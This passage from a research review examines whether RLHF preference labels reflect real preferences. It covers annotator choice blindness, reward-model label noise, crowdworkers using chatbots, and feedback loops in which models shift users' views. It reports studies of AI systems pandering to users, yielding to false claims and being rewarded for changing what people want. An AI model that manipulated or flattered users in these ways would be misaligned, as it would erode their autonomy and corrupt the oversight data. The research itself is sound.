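Users may also give high ratings because they like being agreed with. A woman who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative, and hears that he is, gets both a verdict and support. Researchers could separate the two by randomly varying whether the verdict favors the user. People who want to defer should be fairly happy either way, while people who want support should give lower ratings when the verdict goes against them. Until someone does this, high ratings are a poor reason to train an assistant either to give more verdicts or to withhold them.

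### What makes a value judgement authentic

The study assumes that people have authentic values and that an AI can lead them away from those values. Following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, Sharma and colleagues take these values to be deep principles that guide a person across many situations. They think that people must discover these principles for themselves. On this view, a value judgement is authentic if it fits the person's principles.

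If people construct many of their preferences, this definition often gives no answer. Anthropic's example avoids this problem because it assumes the person wouldn't "normally" put pay ahead of creative work. Maya's values may be entirely her own, but she has no normal ranking of them, so Claude has no ranking to distort if it tells her that her career should come first at her age.

Sharma and colleagues could reply that bets, keyboards and photographs of strangers reveal only shallow preferences, which they explicitly exclude. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gives this reply some support. In three rounds, 200 adults read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. In the second round, some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed AI-written answer. The conversations shifted people's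 priorities towards self-focused values, but only temporarily. If people's priorities return to what they were, people presumably have underlying values that the conversations didn't change. But this wouldn't help Maya if she accepted the job before her own priorities returned.

The classifier's instructions also treat a user's endorsement of a judgement as a sign that it is authentic. By this test, a user who feels clarity or relief and says "I've decided" has developed her values, while one who feels talked into something has had them distorted. But people in the choice-blindness experiments confidently endorsed choices they had never made. An assistant that influenced users skilfully enough that they didn't feel talked into anything would therefore count as developing their values, even if it had distorted them.

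A third option is to look at how the person reached the judgement, for instance whether she heard the other side and did some of the weighing herself. The scale for potential distortion already largely does this, since it records who did the judging, which a reader can see in a transcript even if the user had no earlier view. The rate of 1 in 2,100 is therefore still a reasonable estimate of how often people systematically leave moral judgement to Claude, whatever one thinks about authentic values. But a standard based on process is easy to meet. Maya's assistant met it, and could have met it just as well while recommending that she stay.

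## What annotators' choices record in RLHF data

Paid annotators are harder to flatter than Claude's users, but their labels measure preferences only if the annotators have preferences to report. Several teams have recently tested whether they do.

### Annotators who miss a swapped answer

Wu turned the choice-blindness experiment into an annotation task. Fifty people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset for training assistants. After half of the choices, Wu showed them only the answer they had chosen, on a new page, and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

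Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the rest. For a question about why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant picked an answer about the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Most of the missed swaps were less dramatic than this. Wu had AI models sort the explanations by which answer they fit, then checked the results by hand.

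| What the explanation fitted | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice. One person praised an answer for its extra detail about Columbus, which the answer on the screen didn't have. These participants apparently remembered what they had liked and barely read the new page. People clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only about a fifth of the swaps. Some who didn't point out any of the swaps still described the trick correctly in a questionnaire at the end.

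Wu swapped the answers after participants had chosen, so the swaps did not affect the recorded choices, and the 91% figure is not the share of preference labels that are wrong. Companies that collect labels do not swap answers, seldom ask for reasons, and often keep both answers on the screen. The experiment shows that people are poor at keeping track of which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and why. But someone can pick the better text and still be unable to say a minute later which one it was.

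Wu also found that participants' real choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Even the researchers who built the dataset agreed with their annotators on only 63% of comparisons. Low agreement, like an even split between two answers, doesn't show whether annotators had no view, disagreed or found the answers equally good.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

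Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took the 160,800 training comparisons in the dataset, reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The smaller had 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the larger 2 billion. Wu then tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels, using two measures:

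- **Accuracy** is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose.
- **Margin** is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, averaged over all the test pairs.

The smaller model's margin halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were. Developers usually watch accuracy, so they could easily miss a lot of damage.

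The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the two measures diverge. Suppose 90 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The score gap that fits these choices is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, A loses 18 of its 90 votes and gains 2 of B's 10, which leaves 74 votes against 26. The gap falls to ln(74/26), or about 1.0, which is less than half its original size. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, and that is still A.

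A smaller margin is therefore not necessarily a fault, since it correctly reflects less reliable labels. If every margin shrank by the same proportion, a developer could restore them by multiplying every score by the same number. Changes in how the model ranks answers matter more. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's rankings differed from those of its counterpart trained on the original labels about 11% of the time, and with 30% reversed, about 20% of the time. Some of this difference would probably arise between any two training runs.

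Wu tested whether worse rankings lead to worse answers using best-of-N selection, the same stand-in for training that Anthropic's researchers used. Another model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from a random group of N. Wu then graded the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected answers improved on a random answer. With half the labels reversed, the selected answers didn't improve on a random one at all, which was bound to happen because such labels contain no information.

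Yet every reward model's own scores kept rising as N grew, even those of the model trained on pure noise. This is because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, whatever the numbers mean. A company that tracked only its reward model's scores would therefore mistake this rise for steady progress. Wu's grader is also an imperfect standard, because it was trained on the same dataset, in which people agree so little.

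Random mistakes are also relatively harmless because they tend to cancel out. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the damage was far greater than from reversing the 30% with the largest. Annotators are most likely to lack a firm preference on these close pairs, but an annotator with no view would pick each answer about half the time, reversing only half of the labels rather than all of them. The greater danger is that something irrelevant, such as an answer's length or confident tone, tips most annotators the same way, because those mistakes don't cancel out.

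Using AI judges instead of people would not necessarily help. Wu told 15 models from 2024 and 2025 that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them nearly always corrected the mistake, but they could look back at their own reasoning. When Wu had the models first give only their choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. In another test, Wu described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better, and the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models may be harder to sway.

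### Four kinds of response

To learn how much of a reward model's data is noise, researchers need to examine the annotators' responses. Testing how much noise the model can tolerate doesn't measure this. Ghafouri and colleagues sort the responses into four kinds, which call for different treatment. The examples below are scores out of 100 that the same person gave to the same AI answer on different occasions.

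| Kind of response | Example | How to test for it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Repeat the item later and see if the answer varies for no plausible reason | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Reword the item and see if the answer follows the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
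| Measurement artefact: the task has failed | A reply that merely repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | Change the order of the options, and check whether people interpret the criteria alike | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, in this case not yet settled | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 | See if the answer is stable across time, wording and related questions | Train on it, and keep real disagreements |

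Tests of consistency can't catch some artefacts. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same answers every time, but a company that averaged their labels would be averaging answers to three different questions. To discover this, the company would have to compare groups of annotators statistically or ask them what they thought the word meant.

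The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges with the same model ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. Since they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion of whether an exchange gives anyone a reason for a preference. An annotator might have marked down a cheerful greeting because they had just seen a better one.

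The test for constructed preferences used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. Each annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

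When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined verdict more lenient rather than cancelling out.

Part of the explanation may simply be that someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters could look reliable just because they are harsh. Removing inconsistent annotators would then partly mean removing lenient ones, whose views may be genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether this filtering produces better reward models. In any case, the verdict on nearly one request in five depended on whose ratings were included.

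Ghafouri and colleagues aim their criticism mainly at questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive, and accept that many judgements of quality are probably stable. They add that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract survey question. Lambert says preference data works so well largely because people can tell a good answer from a bad one fairly easily. Ghafouri and colleagues also defend training on some unstable answers. If an annotator would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent as a score gap of about 1.1.

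### Moral choices that change between sessions

Moral questions are useful for studying unstable preferences because people often have strong principles that conflict. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes.

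Each session had 60 of these choices, and participants could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six choices came up twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the facts and which patient appeared on the left to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the facts were evenly balanced. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their more common answer about 35% of the time over six to ten repetitions, so even on the hardest choices, participants as a group were considerably more consistent than chance. Those who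 took longer to decide were slightly less consistent, which is some evidence that carelessness was not the main cause of the inconsistency.

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the choices. Models trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as participants made more choices after the training data was collected. One round of labels may therefore go out of date for some people within days.

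It is unclear whether a developer should try to keep up with these changes. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and their choices alone don't show why. They may have been tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would predict, in which case their later choices are better.

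Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. But in Wu's experiment, some participants gave good reasons for choices they hadn't made. Reasons might be more reliable if people give them before choosing, or if researchers check whether they predict later choices.

### Annotators who ask an AI

A label may also record an AI's preference, if the annotator asked a chatbot which answer to choose. The best measurement so far is in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers persuaded 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and their records of completed tasks. By matching the times, they could see what workers had asked ChatGPT during a task. The data cover 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February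 2026.

ChatGPT had supplied or contributed to an answer in only 1% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over the three years. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but the top 5% accounted for 64% of the cases. Earlier estimates were much higher. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that estimated that 30–40% of workers used AI on a writing task, and another in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used it for open-ended questions. These figures are shares of workers, while the 1% is a share of submissions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

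The platform also matters a great deal. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. The share of participants who showed signs of using AI to write at least one answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The study could not confirm any individual case, but the difference between platforms is too large to dismiss.

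None of these studies measured the specialist annotators whom AI companies hire, so the rate in commercial preference data is unknown. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, just over half of the affected submissions involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal answers, and about half involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Preference labels fit both categories. Prolific's optional AI detector only checks open-ended text, so it would miss a worker who asked ChatGPT which answer was better and clicked on it. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the researchers had confirmed that the instructions prohibited AI and payment had been decided.

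If 1% is roughly right, AI use is a much smaller problem for preference data than people's own inconsistency. But the figure may be too low, because about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect. The share could also be higher in a small team. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had about 40 contractors, and if one of them had let a chatbot make every choice, about 2.5% of the labels would have been the chatbot's. The chatbot's errors would also be less likely to cancel out than random ones, because a chatbot tends to favour the same kinds of answer.

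### Teaching annotators to fit the formula

Developers also influence labels through the instructions they write. They usually look for a formula that fits how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead influenced people to choose the way a formula assumes.

They compared two main assumptions about how people judge a sequence of actions. One is that people prefer the sequence that earns more points in total, and the other is that they prefer the one with better decisions. The two assumptions differ in cases like buying a lottery ticket and winning, where a poor decision has a good result. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid and gains or loses points along the way, then compared pairs of short routes.

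| What the researchers changed | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each route's points, or a measure of how good its decisions were | 39 to 43 | Shifted towards either assumption |
| Taught people to calculate one of these numbers | 10 | Shifted towards either assumption in the same game, but only towards total points in a new game |
| Asked which route had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making", instead of which they preferred | 9 | Shifted slightly towards total points, with no significant shift towards better decisions |

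In most cases, an algorithm that learned from these choices came closer to the game's true scoring rule. But people who learned to add up points made choices that were poor training data, even though they followed that assumption closely. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one reworded question also significantly shifted choices towards an assumption other than the intended one. With nine or ten people per group, the smaller effects are uncertain.

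Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same scoring rule beforehand. It is much less clear for an annotator comparing two pieces of advice about Maya's job offer. If the company asks which answer has better immediate outcomes, the annotator may choose the one that reassures Maya tonight. If it asks which reflects better decision-making, the annotator may choose the one that goes through the rents. An annotator with no prior view on what makes advice good could get one from the question. Her labels would then fit the formula better because the company had supplied the preference, and the company might take that as a sign of better data.

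Simply asking "Which do you prefer?" doesn't avoid this problem, because annotators then have to choose their own standards, which may differ. A specific question at least makes the standard public. In Gabriel's terms, though, a company that trains annotators to apply its own idea of good advice is aligning its model to a norm rather than to the annotators' preferences. That may be a good choice, but the company should then defend the norm instead of pointing to what people prefer.

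### What a data collector can check

The cheapest way to test whether annotators' choices record firm preferences is to show them some of the same comparisons again. Repeating one in twenty adds about 5% to the cost. If an annotator has a firm preference on some pairs and picks at random on the rest, she will give the same answer every time on the first kind and half the time on the second. If she gives the same answer on 80% of the repeats, then she was picking at random on about 40% of the pairs. Real annotators won't fit this model exactly, and some will remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which makes their preferences look firmer than they are. Spacing the repeats over several days would reduce this effect.

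In some of the repeats, the company should also reword the question or swap the left and right answers. If an annotator's choice depends on the answers' positions, it isn't evidence of which answer is better. If her choice changes with the wording, she may still have a preference, but the company should find out what each wording led her to consider before training on either choice.

Annotators should also be able to decline to choose. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. For training, "equally good" and "can't tell" should be separate options. A common way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each answer, which pushes their scores together. That is right when an annotator has judged the answers equally good, but one who can't tell has given no evidence that they are, so her response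 is better left out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded such responses from their data. Some annotators will use these options to save effort, so a company would need to check who uses them unusually often.

AI use is harder to detect, and self-reports probably miss much of it. In a separate survey by Sehgal and colleagues, about 63% of Prolific workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a task, as in the chat histories, that would be about 43% of all workers. Only 11% admitted it when asked directly. The surveyed workers and those in the chat histories differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which works for written answers but not for a single click. Records of tab switching would be more useful for preference labels, though people switch tabs for many reasons. Since a few workers account for most of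 the use, Sehgal and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across all of a worker's tasks.

A company that finds AI-assisted labels can keep them and mark them as doubtful. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written answers in their data, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a warning and 14% kept them without special treatment. If a company marks the doubtful comparisons, it can train one reward model with them and another without them, and see whether the two rank answers differently. It can also ask annotators not to use AI. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among the 50 Prolific workers they asked to avoid it, but so few Prolific workers used AI even without being asked to avoid it that this could be chance.

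## Models trained on people who consult models

A model's leanings can get into training data even if no annotator asks a chatbot which answer to pick. Suppose an annotator asked an assistant last year whether to put her career before her friends, and its answer convinced her that she should. This year she compares two answers to a question like Maya's and sincerely picks the one that puts career first. Her label records her own preference, but an earlier model helped form that preference, and the next model will learn from it.

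The loop has three steps:

1. A model advises people, and some of them shift towards its view.
2. These people rate answers, compare answers for pay, and write posts and articles.
3. A company trains the next model on the ratings and the writing, and people consult that one.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for the general case, in which a model changes the data that developers later use to retrain it. Developers also increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, as *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) points out, so part of the loop can bypass people. The loop can occur even if training doesn't reward a system for influencing people, though *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that common training methods do.

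### An illustration in two lines

The following is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let x be a person's leaning on a scale from 0 (friends first) to 1 (career first), and let m be the leaning of the model's advice. In each round the person moves towards the model by a share a of the gap between them, and retraining moves the model towards the person by a share b:

new x = x + a × (m − x)

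new m = m + b × (x − m)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the gap shrinks by 40% a round, because the two shares add up to 0.4.

| Round | Person | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Eventually | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

The person has moved by 0.45 and the model by only 0.15, but a company that defined misalignment as the gap between its model's advice and its users' preferences would conclude that the problem had disappeared. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.3, the model would do most of the moving and both would settle at 0.35, but the gap would shrink by the same amount each round, so it can't show which of them moved more.

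Not training on users' data doesn't solve this. If b is zero, the model stays at 0.8 and the person moves all the way to it.

### Measuring how far people moved

To find out whether a model has changed people's preferences, a company has to estimate what they would have wanted without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this for systems that choose which posts or videos people see. They train a model on users' past choices to predict how users' preferences change with what they are shown. They then use it to simulate how a new recommender would change those preferences before anyone deploys it.

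The simulated preferences need something to compare them with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random. They call the second kind of change a natural shift. The items that users choose under the new recommender then get a score for how well they fit each set of preferences. These are the results for simulated users:

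| Preferences used for the score | Recommender trained for immediate engagement | Trained for long-term engagement | Trained for long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Preferences they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement looks best when judged only by what users want by then, and worst by both other standards. In the two-line illustration, the same check would mean comparing the final advice of 0.65 with the person's original 0.2, which gives a distance of 0.45 instead of zero.

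Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward shifting users' preferences, so the results don't show how much real recommenders shift them. The method also penalises changes that people might welcome, such as developing a taste for jazz. A baseline is harder to find for a chatbot than for a video feed, because a random selection of videos is still usable but a company couldn't offer random advice about a divorce. Opposite recommendations, as in the pension experiment, may be the closest practical substitute, though they don't show what people would have wanted without any advice.

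### One turn of the loop in a laboratory

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested a feedback loop on a task with a right answer. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants, who at first chose "more sad" about 50% of the time, then saw the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. By the last block of trials, the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's were "more sad" 61% of the time. When other people took the classifier's place, the bias did not grow.

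The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. With no pattern to learn, the best strategy is always to give the more common answer. Something similar could happen with non-attitudes in preference data. If annotators with no real view pick the more confident answer 53% of the time, the reward model will score confident answers only slightly higher, but continued optimization for that score could still make the assistant much more confident. The two-line illustration doesn't show this effect, because neither side can move past the other's starting point.

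The experiment tested perception, not preferences, and went through the loop only once. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that repeating the loop many times could leave a whole population stuck with a false belief. In their formal model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes a new, imperfect measurement every round, and the AI combines everyone's estimates and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfident estimates, and its next broadcast makes the problem worse.

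Whether this gets out of hand depends on one product:

(number of people) × (weight the AI gives each person) × (weight each person gives the AI)

A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. The product is the share of confidence that returns after one pass through the loop. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the right number. If it is more than 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence per round, so early errors are never corrected and the group settles on a wrong number. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give less weight to a larger group's view, so millions of users don't guarantee lock-in.

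This result concerns beliefs that can be true or false. If there is no correct way for Maya to rank friends and career, the loop can't lead her to a false ranking, but it could still make her more certain of one than her own experience justifies.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit debates, and an authority that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, for example, the average rose from near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 to around 0.9. Simple averaging would have left opinions near the middle, so the way the model summarised or revised them presumably pushed them outwards. Unlike real people, the simulated ones had no jobs, friends or memories,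 and they were instructed how far to trust the authority.

In the third part of the study, the researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat's ChatGPT conversations. They used a model to extract concepts from 837,989 conversations and measured how varied the users' concepts were, concentrating on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. On this main measure, variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The better evidence for the hypothesis is that the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. To check that this wasn't just due to a change in who used the site, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences. All six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not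 (p = 0.07).

Even a clear drop would not show that training on users' data caused it. A new version may change what people type simply because it is better at some tasks or responds differently. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. The measure also counts the subjects people raise, not their opinions, so it treats two users who ask about abortion as alike even if they disagree about it.

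### Whether people are becoming more alike

The evidence is stronger for what people produce with AI than for what they want. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work and found that using AI made people's output slightly more alike. But similar wording doesn't have to mean similar thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026, and found that the code became more alike but found no evidence that contestants' approaches did.

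For opinions, the most direct test is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans gave their views on policy proposals before and after a chat with one of six AI models. Most people discussed the proposals, while a control group discussed travel. Individual views moved by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but they did not converge. Their spread (the standard deviation) grew by about 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from the control group (p = 0.07), and the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. In earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals with one another, their views moved closer together.

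Tests with simulated users suggest why the net effect might be small. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch found that the main chatbots all steered conversations away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones, across 61 topics according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. But in *AI Pandering*, ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. A chatbot that both moderates users' views and panders to them could change many individual opinions without making the population's opinions much more or less alike.

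If people let an AI choose for them, their choices may become more alike. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents choosing Facebook pages for 1,000 users picked more popular, less distinctive pages than the users themselves had. The difference was less than half as large when the agent had a description of the user. The users' tastes may not have changed, but a company that trained a model on the agents' choices as if they were the users' own would treat the public's tastes as blander than they are.

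As *Technohybridism* (2026) notes, studies of these effects usually cover single sessions or limited samples, so they can't show what happens after several generations of models.

### Experience, other advisers and other models

The two-line illustration assumes that people learn only from the model. Suppose instead that the person's own experience keeps pulling her back towards 0.2, by a share c of the distance:

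new x = x + a × (m − x) + c × (0.2 − x)

This resembles Friedkin and Johnsen's standard model of opinion change, in which everyone has an "innate opinion" as well as the one they express, as *Countering Election Sway* (2025) explains. With c at 0.1 and no training on users, the person settles at 0.65 and the model stays at 0.8, a gap that a company could notice. With training on users (b at 0.1), her leaning rises to about 0.54 by the fifth round, and then she and the model both drift back toward 0.2. Training on users now helps, because it lets her experience correct the model. But she is still at 0.34 after 50 rounds, and she may have chosen a career long before then.

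The correction works only if her experience is independent of the advice. If she moves to another city because the model recommended it, she will learn what life there is like but not how she would have felt had she stayed. The correction also requires a preference that existed before the chat. Someone who hates her new pillow finds out within days, but a person who constructed her ranking of friends and career during the chat may have no 0.2 to return to. New evidence is not always enough either. The people in Qiu and colleagues' model get some every round, and above the threshold the echo still outweighs it.

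Experience can also correct the average while people lose most of their differences. If experience pulls two people towards 0.2 and 0.6, and one model is trained on both with the same shares as before, the model settles at their average, 0.4. The people end up at 0.35 and 0.45, which removes three quarters of the difference between them.

Friends, relatives and colleagues can limit an AI's influence on a person's opinions. In a simulation for *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral AI had less influence on groups whose members had varied contacts than on groups of similar people. A person who asks an assistant instead of her sister is therefore easier to influence, because she hears more from the AI and less from other people.

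Competing models help only if they differ. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the effects of the six models they tested, so switching models may currently change little. But training on separate audiences could make models differ more. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on synthetic feedback that was either 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions that divide the parties, depending on which model they were copied from. In an earlier experiment, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, so each group could end up agreeing with its own model and disagreeing more with the other group.

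In a smaller test by Törnberg and colleagues, drawing the feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement between copies from 32% to 4%. But a common pool has drawbacks too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop much like the two-line illustration, in which people also learn from one another. When a single AI retrains too quickly on everyone's beliefs, no way of weighting different groups reliably improves what people learn, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs it has already shaped. Several AIs that each learn from one community or topic do reliably improve what people learn. The two results only partly conflict, since Törnberg and colleagues are concerned about groups drifting apart and Acemoglu and colleagues about losing independent information, but a company can't fully pool its feedback and also keep it local.

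Personalisation is the extreme case of the local approach, with one loop per user. If the model adapts to the person faster than she adapts to it, she ends up close to where she started, and people stay different from one another. Qiu and colleagues' threshold is also harder to cross with a single user, because the two weights must then multiply to more than 1, so at least one of the two must give the other's view more weight than its own. Someone who has consulted the same assistant for years might give its view that much weight.

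## A formal model of which preferences to serve when AI can change them

In the two-line illustration, nothing rewarded the model for shifting what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and three colleagues built a mathematical model of cases in which training can reward this. They used it to compare eight ways of deciding whether an AI should serve a person's earlier preferences, her later ones or some combination. They found that each either allows influence that people might object to or stops the AI from doing much.

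Their model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. In an ordinary MDP, a system takes one action at each step and gets a score for the result, and the scoring rule never changes. The extended version, the dynamic-reward MDP, has five parts:

- S, the states the world can be in, such as which city Maya lives in;
- A, the actions the AI can take, which usually include doing nothing;
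- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects her scores, including her preferences, beliefs and mood;
- R, the scoring rule, which gives the score that a person with a particular θ would assign to an action and its result;
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the AI's action.

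The transition rule represents the AI's influence, because the AI's action can change θ and therefore how the person scores everything afterwards. A person with one θ can also score what happens while she has a different θ. For example, sober people often have firm views about what they should be allowed to do when drunk.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the paper's terms, a policy influences a person if her θ develops differently than it would have if the AI had always done nothing. This includes side effects the AI didn't intend. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that scores best on it influences her.

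### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, in which case he returns to his usual self. These are his scores for each action:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he usually is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

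The usual Bob wants never to see this content, even if he later becomes a believer, whereas the believer always wants to see it. No policy is best by both sets of scores, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Bob normally scores the first piece of conspiracy content at −100, but once he is a believer, he scores every later piece at 100.

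| Number of steps | Total if the AI always does nothing | Total if it always shows the content |
|---|---|---|
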